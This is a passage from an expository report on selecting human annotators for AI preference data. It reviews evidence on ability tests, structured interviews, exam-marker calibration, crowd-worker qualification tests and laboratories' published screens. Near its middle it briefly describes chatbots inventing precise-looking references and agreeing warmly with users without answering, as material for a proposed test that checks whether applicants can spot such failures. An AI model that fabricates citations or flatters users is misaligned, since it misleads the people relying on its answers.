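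Researchers had calculated some of the ratios, instead of measuring them, from the share of applicants a company reported hiring. They assumed the company had chosen those applicants on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this assumption against SAT scores from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had used only the SAT, the ratio would have been 1.54. The measured ratio was 1.2, because colleges also consider grades, essays and other factors.

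Hunter's Employment Service data contained no applicant pools, so he combined the scores of workers in all the jobs and treated the result as the applicant pool for each one. By this measure, the scores of workers in a typical job had only 67% of the full spread, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Employers would have narrowed the spread that much indirectly only if they had selected on something that correlated about .90 with the reasoning test and rejected more than half of their applicants. Sackett and colleagues find this implausible. They also point to 264 later studies from the same program, in which workers' scores kept 94% of the spread and the ratio was only 1.06.

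Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they had no trustworthy information about applicants. They accept that this makes their estimates slightly too low, but they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They averaged the Employment Service studies with two European meta-analyses and got .31. No assumptions they considered reasonable brought the estimate close to .51. It rose to .34 with the most indirect restriction they thought plausible, and reached .36 with a lower figure for the reliability of supervisors' ratings.

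Studies from this century found an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an average correlation of .16 before any correction. Correcting for error in the performance ratings, and for range restriction in the studies that had followed applicants, raised it to .22. This isn't a fully independent check, because Sackett was also an author of the conference poster that first reported the work. But the uncorrected averages in the older datasets ranged from .21 to .29, so the dispute about corrections can't easily explain the difference. One possible reason, which Sackett and colleagues mention, is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and supervisors give more weight to teamwork, which depends less on reasoning.

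### The case for the older estimate

Defenders of ability tests object that Hunter measured the narrowing of test scores, while Sackett's group only reasoned about it. Hunter compared the spread of scores in each sample, which the Employment Service's manual reported, with the spread in the working population. If scores vary less in the samples, these defenders say, a researcher should correct for the difference even without knowing its cause.

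Hunter compared workers with the whole workforce. A fair objection is that this group is too broad, because people who apply for a particular job are more alike, but Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that applicants' scores varied only about 10% less than those of the workforce. Reducing Hunter's ratio by 10% lowers his estimate from .51 to about .46, which is still far above .31. Sackett and colleagues accept that such an adjustment could be reasonable in principle, but they doubt the ratio of 1.5 itself, which the later Employment Service studies didn't reproduce.

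The critics also argue that the range of scores among current employees could narrow because the company is re-examining a test it already uses for hiring, because weak employees lose their jobs and strong ones are promoted, or because some of the best candidates turn down the offer. Oh, Le and Roth set out conditions under which this effect would be large. Sackett and his co-authors replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favor correcting whenever the necessary information exists. They agree that such conditions occur but think they are too uncommon to describe most of the studies. The original reports often omit how the employees were hired, so neither side can prove its point from them.

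Another argument is that ability tests show similar validity whether researchers test applicants or current employees, so both groups must have similar range restriction. This argument is weaker for the Employment Service data because employers in that program never saw the applicants' scores. No one was hired on the test in either kind of study, so Sackett's account would also predict similar results.

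Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that workers in any one occupation are more alike in cognitive ability than people in general, even when no employer tests for it. People tend to end up in jobs that match their ability, and employers select on education and interviews, both of which are related to ability.

He is probably right about this, but it matters when the sorting takes place. An employer wants to know how well a test will distinguish among the people who apply. If would-be physicists sort themselves before anyone advertises a job, the applicants really are alike, and a correction that treats them as a cross-section of the country will overstate how well the test distinguishes among them. Sorting that happens after people apply does call for a correction. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General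 Mental Ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) identifies using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools as a source of overprediction. That supports Sackett's conclusion that the old figure was too high, though for a somewhat different reason.

At the other extreme, Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that the old corrections had been too small, and that earlier work had underestimated the correlation between ability and job performance by about 25%. Every test score contains some chance error, and hiring on a basis other than the test doesn't reduce that error. A given narrowing of the scores therefore reflects a larger narrowing of real ability, which is why Hunter and his co-authors want a larger correction. For the same reason, any given hiring method will narrow the scores less than it narrows ability, which is why Sackett's group expects so little narrowing in the first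 place. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much narrowing there was and which population to measure it against.

Some objections are unrelated to range restriction. The 1998 figure applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new one combines jobs of all complexity levels. Kulikowski considers the comparison unfair because ability predicts performance better in complex jobs. Critics also suspect that many recent studies were designed to show that some new test improves on ability tests, and that researchers are more likely to publish such studies when ability tests predict performance poorly.

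How performance is measured may matter more than either of these. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites Project A, a large US Army study from the 1980s. Ability correlated only .15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but .65 with general soldiering proficiency, both corrected for range restriction. The project's measures included hands-on tests, such as repairing a broken radio while an observer checked off each step. These tests show what soldiers can do when someone is watching, so something that predicts test results well will not necessarily predict everyday work well. Even so, a single figure for "job performance" hides the large difference between the two correlations. An item-by-item audit of an annotator's choices is more like the radio test than like a supervisor's general impression, so ability might predict audited annotation better than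 .22 or .31 would suggest.

*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and four colleagues, affirms the case for using ability tests in both hiring and admissions. The colleagues include Oh, as well as Ones and Viswesvaran, who have long defended such tests. The evidence supports a real relationship between ability and performance, and on the more recent data an average correlation of .22 to .31 with supervisors' ratings looks more believable than .51. But nobody knows how widely applicants' scores varied in most of the original studies, and reanalysing the same correlations won't reveal it. New studies could measure this variation. Sackett and colleagues suggest that an employer who tests current staff should give the same test to a group of applicants, without using their scores, and compare the spread in the two groups. Annotation companies that test every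 applicant already have this information if they keep the scores of the people they reject.

### Structured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms a general impression. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions, which the employer has written in advance from a job analysis, and scores each answer on a scale that describes poor, acceptable and good answers. Some questions ask about past behavior ("tell me about a time when..."), and others describe a situation and ask what the applicant would do.

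An interviewer might show an applicant for an annotation job two answers to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller, one correct and the other longer and friendlier but with the wrong dose. The applicant would get the lowest score for choosing the friendlier answer because of its tone, a middle score for choosing the correct answer but being unable to say why, and the top score for identifying the wrong dose and explaining how to check it.

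Structure makes interview scores more reliable, which in turn raises their validity. Asking every applicant the same questions makes their scores comparable, which they wouldn't be if one talked about hiking and another about chemistry. Prepared questions also keep the interview focused on the job, and a written scale leaves less room for interviewers' moods or their preference for people like themselves.

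Sackett and colleagues combined two meta-analyses, and in both, structured interviews predicted job performance better than unstructured ones. The validities were .37 against .27 in the first, from 1994, and .45 against .18 in the second, from 2014. Structured interviews clearly do better, but how much better is uncertain, partly because the figures for unstructured interviews rest on only 32 studies and about 3,100 people. The correction for range restriction had also inflated these estimates. The 2014 researchers had no data on how employers had selected the people in most of their studies, so they assumed that only 5% of applicants had been hired, which helped raise their estimate for structured interviews to .70.

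The structured interview ranks first in the table, but it is still a risky choice because its validity ranges from .18 to .66 across the middle 80% of settings. Its average also rests on less evidence, with 105 studies and 7,864 people compared with 884 studies and almost 89,000 people for ability tests. Kulikowski asks how Maria, a manager who runs a small local company, could use the finding that structured interviews work. There is no standard one to buy, and putting a random list of questions in a fixed order probably won't predict anything. He also complains that nobody is sure what interviews measure, which could be personality, ability, knowledge or some mixture. These complaints are reasonable, as "structured" describes how an interview is conducted and the questions can still be bad.

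Interviews conducted by software, like the one Katya had with Melvin before joining Mercor, raise the same problem more acutely. Software can ask 10,000 people identical questions and score their answers by the same rules, so it could provide a good deal of structure at a low cost per applicant. This would remove one of the main drawbacks of structured interviews, which Sackett and colleagues describe as hard to use with very many applicants. They mention research on automated scoring of recorded video interviews as one way around it, but in 2023 they were still waiting for enough evidence to compare such methods with traditional ones, so the .42 in the table is for interviews conducted by people.

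It would be a mistake to apply that figure to automated interviews that score cadence and enunciation, as some in annotation do. Such a system may score the same recording identically every time and still measure something that has little to do with comparing two written answers. An automated interview that asked every applicant about the painkiller question, and scored whether they found the wrong dose, would much more plausibly resemble the interviews in the research.

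### Choosing tests for annotators

Predictors designed for a particular job do best on average. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests, biographical questionnaires and work samples all predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for testing samples of job behavior over signs of general traits. For a buyer of annotation, it favors a trial task, a short test of the relevant subject and perhaps a structured interview over an off-the-shelf reasoning test, a degree requirement or a chat with a recruiter.

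A biographical questionnaire asks applicants about their past activities and achievements, and the employer scores the answers by which ones were associated with success among earlier hires. Few ordinary employers can build one, because it takes time and a very large number of hires. A company with thousands of annotators and a record of every choice they have made is unusually well placed to try. It would have to check the scoring key on people who weren't used to create it, since with enough questions some answers will correlate with success by chance. The method also doesn't explain why an answer predicts good work, so the company would have trouble justifying a rejection to the applicant.

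The averages in the table don't guarantee how well a particular company's test will predict performance. For integrity tests, which try to identify people likely to steal or break rules, the .31 in the table is the average of two meta-analyses with results of .44 and .18. Sackett and a colleague compared the two in detail and couldn't find out why they differed. For other predictors, some of the reasons results vary are easier to guess. One label may cover very different tests, one employer may design its test more carefully than another, and "overall performance" may include teamwork in one study and only output in the next.

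Sackett and colleagues advise cautious employers to look at the lower end of the range as well as the average. The lower end is .21 for the work sample and .18 for the structured interview, which makes the work sample slightly safer even though its average is .09 lower. The biographical questionnaire does better than either, at .26. Sackett and colleagues also recommend looking for studies of similar jobs and similar tests, which are more useful to an employer than an average over many dissimilar ones.

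Combining tests improves prediction more than looking for a perfect one. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of five predictors: ability, conscientiousness, biographical data, structured interviews and integrity tests. The combinations averaged .51 with the old estimates and .47 with the new ones, a much smaller drop than for some of the individual tests. With situational judgment tests as a sixth predictor, the best weighting of all six reaches .61. Without the ability test, it still reaches .56, whereas under the old estimates leaving that test out would have lowered validity by .20. These figures are calculated from average correlations, not measured at a company that gave all six tests, and few applicants would complete six tests for a job that pays $12 an hour.

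A second test helps most when it measures something the first one misses. Two tests that each have a validity of .33 reach a combined validity of .47 if their scores are uncorrelated, .38 if they correlate .50, and .34 if they correlate .90, a gain hardly worth the applicant's time. A trial task followed by similar items from the same writers is close to the .90 case, although the extra items would make the score more reliable. A trial task followed by questions on the subject matter should predict performance better.

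There is still an argument for an ability test in annotation because the work changes quickly, as it did for Katya. A work sample that fits one project may be out of date by the next, and designing, scoring and checking a new one each time costs money. An ability test is cheap, ready to use and not tied to any one set of guidelines. Kulikowski stresses that ability also predicts how fast people learn, and Sackett and colleagues agree that it remains the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. They add that nobody has yet re-examined that evidence for the same errors in correcting for range restriction. Training for annotators is rarely long, but someone who moves to a new project every week has to learn new rules every week. For a company that hires for a pool rather than for one project, speed of learning may be worth testing alongside the work itself.

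## Evidence from people hired to judge or to enter data

Exam markers, job interviewers and online crowd workers are a better guide to preference annotation than mechanics are, because they also produce judgments, while a mechanic's repair can be checked by seeing whether the gearbox runs. Research on these workers doesn't cover preference annotators themselves, and laboratories publish little about how they choose theirs. A company deciding whether to give annotators a reasoning test or an interview therefore has to rely largely on evidence from other jobs, which is less useful the less those jobs resemble annotation.

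| Job | What the worker does | What counts as correct | Main difference from preference annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marker | Reads a student's answer and scores it using a written rubric | The score experts agreed on | Judges one text at a time |
| Interviewer or assessor | Watches someone and rates their traits or performance | Experts' ratings, or the person's own questionnaire | Judges people, not texts |
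| Crowd worker checking code | Reads part of a program and says whether it contains a known fault | The actual location of the fault | Every item has a checkable answer |
| Crowd worker labeling images | Chooses a label for a photograph | The researchers' label | Involves almost no reading |
| Data-entry or call-center worker | Repeats one routine task | Output per hour, or length of stay | Involves little judgment |

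Of these jobs, exam marking is the closest to data annotation. Markers read hundreds of unfamiliar texts and apply rules that someone else wrote, and their employer mixes in answers with known scores. Markers don't usually compare two texts as annotators do, but NVIDIA's annotators also scored each response from 1 to 5 before choosing between them. Work in all these jobs can be checked against a correct answer or an expert standard, so evidence from them applies best to items like the football question and least to a choice between two short stories.

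### Qualifying tests for exam markers

Before they mark real exams, many markers have to pass a *calibration* test, which is effectively a trial task in which they score essays whose correct scores experts have already settled. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, studied calibration for the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American graduate schools use in admissions. She asked 45 raters to score 75 essays as a calibration test and then another 100 essays on the same topic. Raters who were more accurate on the first set were also more accurate on the second. Longer tests were more reliable and predicted later accuracy better, but she considered the correlation with later accuracy reasonable even for a test of 10 essays.

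The 10-essay test also gave 87% of raters the same pass or fail result as the 75-essay test. How good that figure is depends on how many raters passed the 75-essay test. If 80% did, a short test that passed everyone would match its results for 80% of raters.

Conditions in this study favored a strong link because the raters scored essays on a single topic in a controlled setting, whereas real markers work for weeks on many questions. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers real scoring work. In 2017, 1,329 raters scored short written answers by American schoolchildren on a scale from 0 to 2. They studied a rubric and sample answers, practiced with feedback, and then had to match the experts' score on at least 7 out of 10 answers. They had two attempts, and they failed an attempt if they gave a 0 to an answer worth 2, or the reverse.

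Once the raters started work, about one in 20 of their answers was to a hidden gold item. They gave these items 644,670 scores, or about 485 per rater. By comparison, NVIDIA's average annotator made about 19 choices in total.

Raters who agreed with the experts more often in the qualifying test were slightly more accurate afterwards. Raters' average error was .16 points, and each extra percentage point of agreement in the test lowered it by less than .001. The difference in average error between a perfect test record and a bare pass at 70% was therefore less than .03 points. Raters who qualified despite missing by two points in one of their attempts averaged .02 points more error than colleagues with the same level of agreement.

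Large misses therefore carry some extra information. Ricker-Pedley similarly found that a rule failing anyone with a large miss correlated better with later accuracy, but it made short tests much worse at sorting raters into passes and fails. This is probably because large misses are rare, so whether a rater makes one in a 10-essay test is mostly luck. A company could reasonably take points off for a large miss in a short trial task, but rejecting an applicant for a single one would be harsh.

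### Why the link looks so weak

In the school-test study, differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, but they were large enough to matter to an employer who needs thousands of answers scored. That share is small because it describes variation in single scores, and whether a single score is right depends mostly on chance and on how hard the answer is to mark. The variance between raters was .004, so the standard deviation was about .06. A rater one standard deviation worse than average would be off by about .22 points per answer instead of .16, or almost 40% more.

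The same numbers show why a short test has trouble finding these raters. After the study had allowed for raters, teams, questions and the difficulty of each answer, a variance of .100 remained in single scores. If answers in a qualifying test behaved like the hidden gold items, the reliability of a test with $n$ answers would be roughly

$$\frac{.004}{.004 + .100/n}$$

That gives a reliability of .29 for 10 answers, .44 for 20 and .75 for 75. The formula leaves out the difficulty of the answers because everyone takes the same test. Applicants probably differ more than trained raters do, so the test would be more reliable for them than these figures suggest. The school raters also typically qualified on several questions, which would have made their average score more reliable than a score on a single set of 10. Even so, a company can't rely much on an applicant's results on 10 items.

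Other features of the study may also have made the link look weaker than it was. Every rater had passed the test, which restricted the range of scores. Supervisors gave feedback to raters who were struggling on the gold items, which would shrink differences that the test had correctly predicted. But if the same experts scored the qualifying answers and the gold items, their scoring habits could have inflated the link.

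Raters' accuracy depended much more on which answer they were marking than on who they were, and differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* cites Wolfe and colleagues (2016), who found that shorter essays with more varied vocabulary were easier to score. Length and range of vocabulary explained a quarter of the variation in how easy essays were to score. NVIDIA's annotators read about a thousand words per item, so an annotator given the longest conversations could look careless beside a colleague with short ones. Giving everyone the same trial items avoids this problem, but an audit of ordinary work has to adjust for differences between items.

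Individual raters' accuracy also rose and fell from day to day, although the group as a whole neither improved nor declined over time. A test taken before hiring can't predict these daily changes.

### Tests for crowd workers

Crowd workers are a harder case for selection than school-test raters, because an open online task attracts people who have never done anything like it. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk look for eight real bugs in open-source programs. For each question, workers judged whether a particular part of the program, such as a loop, had an issue that might explain the failure. They answered yes, no or "I don't know" and had to explain their answer. Judging someone else's code is much like what a preference annotator does on programming items, except that here the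 researchers knew where each bug was.

Before starting, workers took a five-question test on what short programs would do, and needed three correct answers to pass. Of the 1,698 who took it, 648 passed, and 497 of those finished at least one task. Test scores correlated with accuracy at a Kendall's tau of only .13. Leaving ties aside, this means that the better scorer on the test was also the more accurate worker in about 56 or 57 of every 100 pairs of workers. A tau of .13 is equivalent to roughly .20 on the scale used for other correlations in this field.

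The low correlation understates the test's value. The test had already removed more than 60% of the people who took it, so the correlation covers only workers who scored three, four or five. Adriano and van der Hoek also judged each worker's accuracy on just the first three answers. If workers' long-run accuracy averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a score based on three answers would have a reliability of about .26, and a true correlation of .40 would show up as about .20. The real spread could be larger or smaller, but using only three answers would lower the correlation either way.

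In the same study, Adriano and van der Hoek got a more encouraging result when they combined workers' answers. With all 497 workers, 79% of the places the crowd flagged as faulty really were. With only the 194 workers who had perfect test scores, this rose to 94%, and the smaller group still found all eight bugs. But they tried many ways of filtering the workers on the same eight bugs, so some of the improvement may be luck. A fair check would apply the chosen filter to new bugs.

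### A test borrowed from another task

A test designed for one annotation project would save money if it also worked for the next. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, tried this with two tasks using photographs of cattle. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane, which appears during calving, was visible behind a cow. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, which of four descriptions fitted the picture. Each task had its own short test. The researchers also recruited an unscreened group and a group of workers Amazon had certified as "Masters".

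Three workers labeled each picture, and the researchers combined their answers. The table gives the share of combined labels that were correct, with the number of workers in brackets.

| How workers qualified | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 91.3% (194) | 64.5% (40) |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |
| Had Amazon's badge | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |

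On the hard task, selecting workers with the test designed for it raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points. Selecting them with the easy task's test raised it by 7.2 points, about 60% as much. On the easy task, workers who had passed the hard task's test did better than those who had passed the easy task's test. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests may partly measure general qualities such as diligence.

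That explanation is plausible, but the groups were very small. The researchers based their significance tests on thousands of pictures, but as few as 16 people supplied the answers, so two or three excellent workers could have raised a whole group's results. The screened workers had also taken a test and come back when invited, which could have selected diligent people even if their scores meant nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to invite back some workers who had failed.

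Both tasks also used pictures from cattle farms and required the same careful looking. A team collecting preference data could probably reuse a close-reading test when it moves from travel advice to cooking advice. It would be much riskier to assume that the travel test identifies people who can judge a mathematical proof.

### General ability and knowledge of what is being judged

If a test partly measures general qualities, a company might prefer to measure those qualities directly. Psychologists who study interviewers and assessors have asked what makes someone a "good judge" of other people. De Kock, Lievens and Born (2018), in *The profile of the 'Good Judge' in HRM*, reviewed 54 studies from nine decades and combined the ones with usable results. In most of the studies, participants rated someone they had watched or read about at work or in an interview, and researchers compared these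 ratings with a standard such as experts' ratings.

| Quality of the judge | Studies | Average correlation with accuracy | Out of 100 judges, how many fall in the same half on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how personality shows in behavior | 8 | .31 | 60 |
| Cognitive ability | 14 | .18 | 56 |
| Openness to experience | 8 | .10 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | .09 | 53 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | .01 | 50 |

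(The last column is a calculation from the correlations, using median splits as before.)

These correlations are not corrected for unreliable measures or range restriction, so they aren't comparable with the operational validities for ordinary jobs. For cognitive ability, the fair comparison is the uncorrected averages in ordinary jobs, which ran from .16 to .29. At .18, reasoning ability predicts accurate judgment of people about as well as it predicts job performance in general. Most of the judges were university students, who differ less in ability than the public does, and this probably lowered the correlation. Admitting only graduates to an annotation project would lower it in the same way.

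The relationship between ability and accuracy may also flatten out. In a 1987 experiment by Smither and Reilly, 90 people rated videotapes of simulated work, and the moderately intelligent raters were more accurate than both the least and the most intelligent. This raises the possibility that ability stops helping once someone has enough of it to follow the task, but one small experiment isn't a reason to turn away very bright applicants. Other researchers expect ability to matter more when judges have a lot of complicated information to absorb. A long technical conversation fits that description better than a two-line exchange.

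The table shows essentially no relation between conscientiousness and accuracy, which is surprising because careful, orderly people ought to make good raters. The trait could still matter for annotators who do the same work for months, since participants in a short laboratory study may all pay attention, whatever their usual habits. But these results don't justify using a personality questionnaire to choose annotators.

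The best predictor was what psychologists call *dispositional reasoning*, an understanding of how traits, behavior and situations are related. It includes knowing which trait a behavior suggests and which traits tend to occur together, and making allowances for the situation. Someone good at this wouldn't conclude that a job applicant is an anxious person just because she seemed nervous in an interview, since most people are nervous in interviews.

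In an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues (2005), 122 students judged the personalities of applicants in recorded interviews and of people they knew. Dispositional reasoning correlated between .41 and .52 with their accuracy, depending on the measure, compared with about .25 for general ability. De Kock, Lievens and Born (2015), in *An in-depth look at dispositional reasoning and interviewer accuracy*, tested 146 managers and found smaller correlations. Three dispositional reasoning skills correlated with accuracy: knowing which traits occur together (.33), allowing for the situation (.26), and reading traits from behavior (.14). These skills still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

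Part of the advantage may come from how closely the test resembles the task, since judging which traits go together is quite close to rating someone's traits. Nearly all the research also took place in laboratories. De Kock and colleagues count only three field studies, and very few studies that checked whether a judge's ratings predicted anything outside the study, such as how well the person being rated later did the job.

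Even with those reservations, the advantage of specific knowledge matches the results of job knowledge tests in ordinary work. For preference annotators, the counterpart to knowing how personality shows in behavior would be knowing how chatbots go wrong. An applicant might know that a chatbot can invent a precise-looking reference, or agree warmly with the user without answering the question. In a short test, applicants could read a fluent paragraph containing a false citation and say what they would check first. Whether such a test works is an open question, but the research on judges gives more reason to try it than to use a personality test.

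In a 1991 study of 100 people, Hauenstein and Alexander found that raters were more accurate if their own idea of good performance already matched the formal criteria. Likewise, an annotator who likes short, direct answers will find it easier to follow guidelines that favor them. This is a good reason to test whether applicants' tastes match the guidelines, but only in projects meant to extend the developer's own judgment.

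Harsh or generous marking is separate from accuracy. Murphy and Balzer's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only .05 between accuracy and the usual measures of rating errors, which include leniency. Someone who gives almost every response a 4 or a 5 may still pick the better response nearly every time. A company that mainly uses comparisons between responses shouldn't reject applicants just because the scores they give run high.

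### Degrees, experience and badges

All the school-test raters had a four-year degree. Neither those with higher degrees nor current teachers were more accurate than the other raters, and people who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. The study had 1,329 raters and hundreds of scores from each, so it was large enough to detect a sizable advantage.

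*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes studies of England's national examinations in which people with very different backgrounds marked English papers with about equal accuracy. However, Meadows and Billington (2010) found that experienced markers were slightly more consistent than people with neither subject knowledge nor teaching experience. Leckie and Baird (2011) found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders had similar overall accuracy on an English essay.

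Subject knowledge may matter more when an answer is hard to evaluate. Suto and colleagues (2011) studied a biology examination and found that the relationship between markers' education and their accuracy changed on questions that took more thought to mark. Their study included people who had failed to qualify, so it covered a wider range of markers than a real examination would. None of this evidence undermines NVIDIA's rule that annotators of scientific items need a relevant degree, because most of it concerns English answers. Any educated adult can read those, but someone without training in chemistry could miss a subtle error in a chemistry answer.

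Unlike in exam marking, experience predicted accuracy in the bug-finding study. Years of programming had a Kendall's tau of .18 with accuracy, slightly higher than the test's .13. This difference from exam marking makes sense because the crowd included hobbyists and undergraduates as well as professional developers. Those who passed the test reported an average of 7.8 years of programming, and those who failed reported 3.7. Among the professionals, accuracy rose from 57% in the least experienced quarter to 75% in the third quarter and then stayed there. Experience seems to help until people know the basics and to add little after that, which fits its near-zero validity among people already qualified for a job.

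The programmers in that study also had less reason to lie than annotators applying for work at $75 an hour, since reporting more experience didn't improve their chances of admission. Only 57% of the self-described professional developers passed a five-question programming test, so a company that accepted the job title as proof would have admitted the other 43% too. Adriano and van der Hoek suggest that some developers may not have taken the test seriously, but they have no good explanation.

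Amazon's Masters badge was even weaker evidence of skill. Workers with the badge were more accurate than unscreened workers on the easy cattle task but less accurate on the hard one (52.8% versus 64.5%). There were only 26 badge holders, so the size of that gap is unreliable. Still, a vendor's "expert" label deserves the same suspicion unless the vendor explains what workers had to do to earn it.

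A marker's training, as well as her background, can affect her accuracy. In research on England's A-level examinations, the team markers trained in accounted for 8 to 16% of the variation in accuracy. In the American school tests, where the company used scripted videos to give remote raters the same lessons as on-site raters, teams accounted for less than 1%. The studies differ in many other ways, so the videos may not be the reason for the smaller figure. But the comparison slightly supports the suggestion that training explains the gap between Scale AI's and Translated's annotators.

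### Tests that predict who will stay

An employer can buy a hiring test that works but gives no information about the quality of anyone's judgment. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for one kind of low-skilled service job. They couldn't name the job but described it as similar to data entry, grading standardized tests or working in a call center. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire covering technical skills, personality, reasoning, fit with the job and situations that might arise at work. The testing company then rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had correlated with good performance among earlier workers.

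The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare people hired at the same location before and after its introduction. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and the share who stayed a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Longer stays were valuable to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training. Firms that choose to buy a test probably expect to benefit from it, so other firms might gain less.

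Hoffman and colleagues had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and it was much the same whether the test had rated them green, yellow or red. Managers may have hired red applicants only when something else about them was impressive, which would hide a difference that existed among all applicants. But the test also may not predict how fast people work, since the testing company advertised it as a way to reduce turnover.

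Annotation companies have some reason to care how long annotators stay, since those who stay longer repay the cost of training and make enough choices for a reliable audit. But an annotator who always picks the longer response does more damage the longer they stay. Output per hour is an even worse measure, because the quickest way to raise it is to stop reading the responses. A company that scored a hiring questionnaire to predict either measure could end up selecting people who stay or work fast but judge poorly.

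The study also examined what happened when managers overruled the test. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while someone with a better score did. The average manager made about a fifth of the possible exceptions. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, and there was no sign that they produced more while they were there. If managers had mainly overruled the test when they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

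Some of these exceptions may not have been real. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined the job would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location and adjusting for each manager's applicant pool, but they couldn't remove it. Managers might also have chosen people for qualities, such as politeness, that neither measure captures.

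The result is a reason not to hire an annotator who failed the trial task just because she did well in a friendly chat. The one exception worth considering is when an applicant's written explanation shows that she lost points because the answer key was wrong. The company should then correct the key and rescore everyone who took the test, since other applicants may have failed for the same reason without getting a chance to argue.

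## Building and scoring a trial task

The research favors testing applicants on the comparisons they would make in the job, but a trial task can still have the wrong items, a faulty answer key or too few questions. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic took very different approaches to choosing annotators, according to accounts they published in 2022 and 2023.

### What laboratories and their suppliers have tested

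For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave applicants four tasks. Applicants flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political content, and ranked several responses to each of a set of user prompts. Researchers had labeled the same material and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants also wrote responses to a few prompts that called for tact, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI asked for this list because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic.

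Ouyang and colleagues set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and the rankings and 6 out of 7 on the writing, but they made the final choice subjectively. Hoffman and colleagues' results for managers who overruled a hiring test are a reason to be wary of that subjective choice. But Ouyang and colleagues worked from anonymized answers, so they couldn't favor someone they had liked in an interview.

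Meta's applicants faced a longer series, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes.

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
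| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on at least 27 |
| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Writing has so much weight here because Meta's annotators also wrote example answers for training the model. A company that buys only comparisons could drop the fourth test and most of the first. Using fewer tests would also reject fewer good applicants, because someone with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing them all.

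Anthropic screened workers by their conversations with the model instead of testing their judgment directly. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge the model's responses better. They invited American workers with Amazon's Masters badge, identified the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that spot-checking the workers' writing was simpler than checking their judgments of responses.

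When the researchers later compared their choices with the crowd workers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Workers also often preferred responses with broken web links. A weak result isn't surprising, because writing ability is a sign of good judgment rather than a sample of it. But Anthropic also valued variety and let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so the low agreement may have had little to do with how it chose them.

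Companies have published less about their screens since then. Chalkidis recently criticized developers for not disclosing how they collect human feedback. Dias (2026) writes in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that large technology companies usually don't name their data suppliers, and that workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. The automated video interview is the best-documented screen at suppliers. bianet found applicants on Reddit, including people with doctorates, who couldn't see a pattern in who passed.

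Some companies also test their current workers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labeled data for its chatbot, Grok. The Decoder reports that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts, supposedly to determine their future roles. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* places the tests on a Thursday and the layoffs on the Friday night. xAI wanted fewer generalists and more specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. A test is a sensible way to find out whether a generalist knows enough medicine to switch, but an audit of months of recorded choices would show far more reliably than a test how well she does her present job.

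### Sampling items from the live work

A trial task should contain the same mix of items as the project. If 30% of the live prompts concern programming and 20% come from long conversations, a 50-item trial should have about 15 programming items and 10 from long conversations. Someone who writes trial items from scratch will probably produce short, tidy ones and so test applicants on an easier job than the real one.

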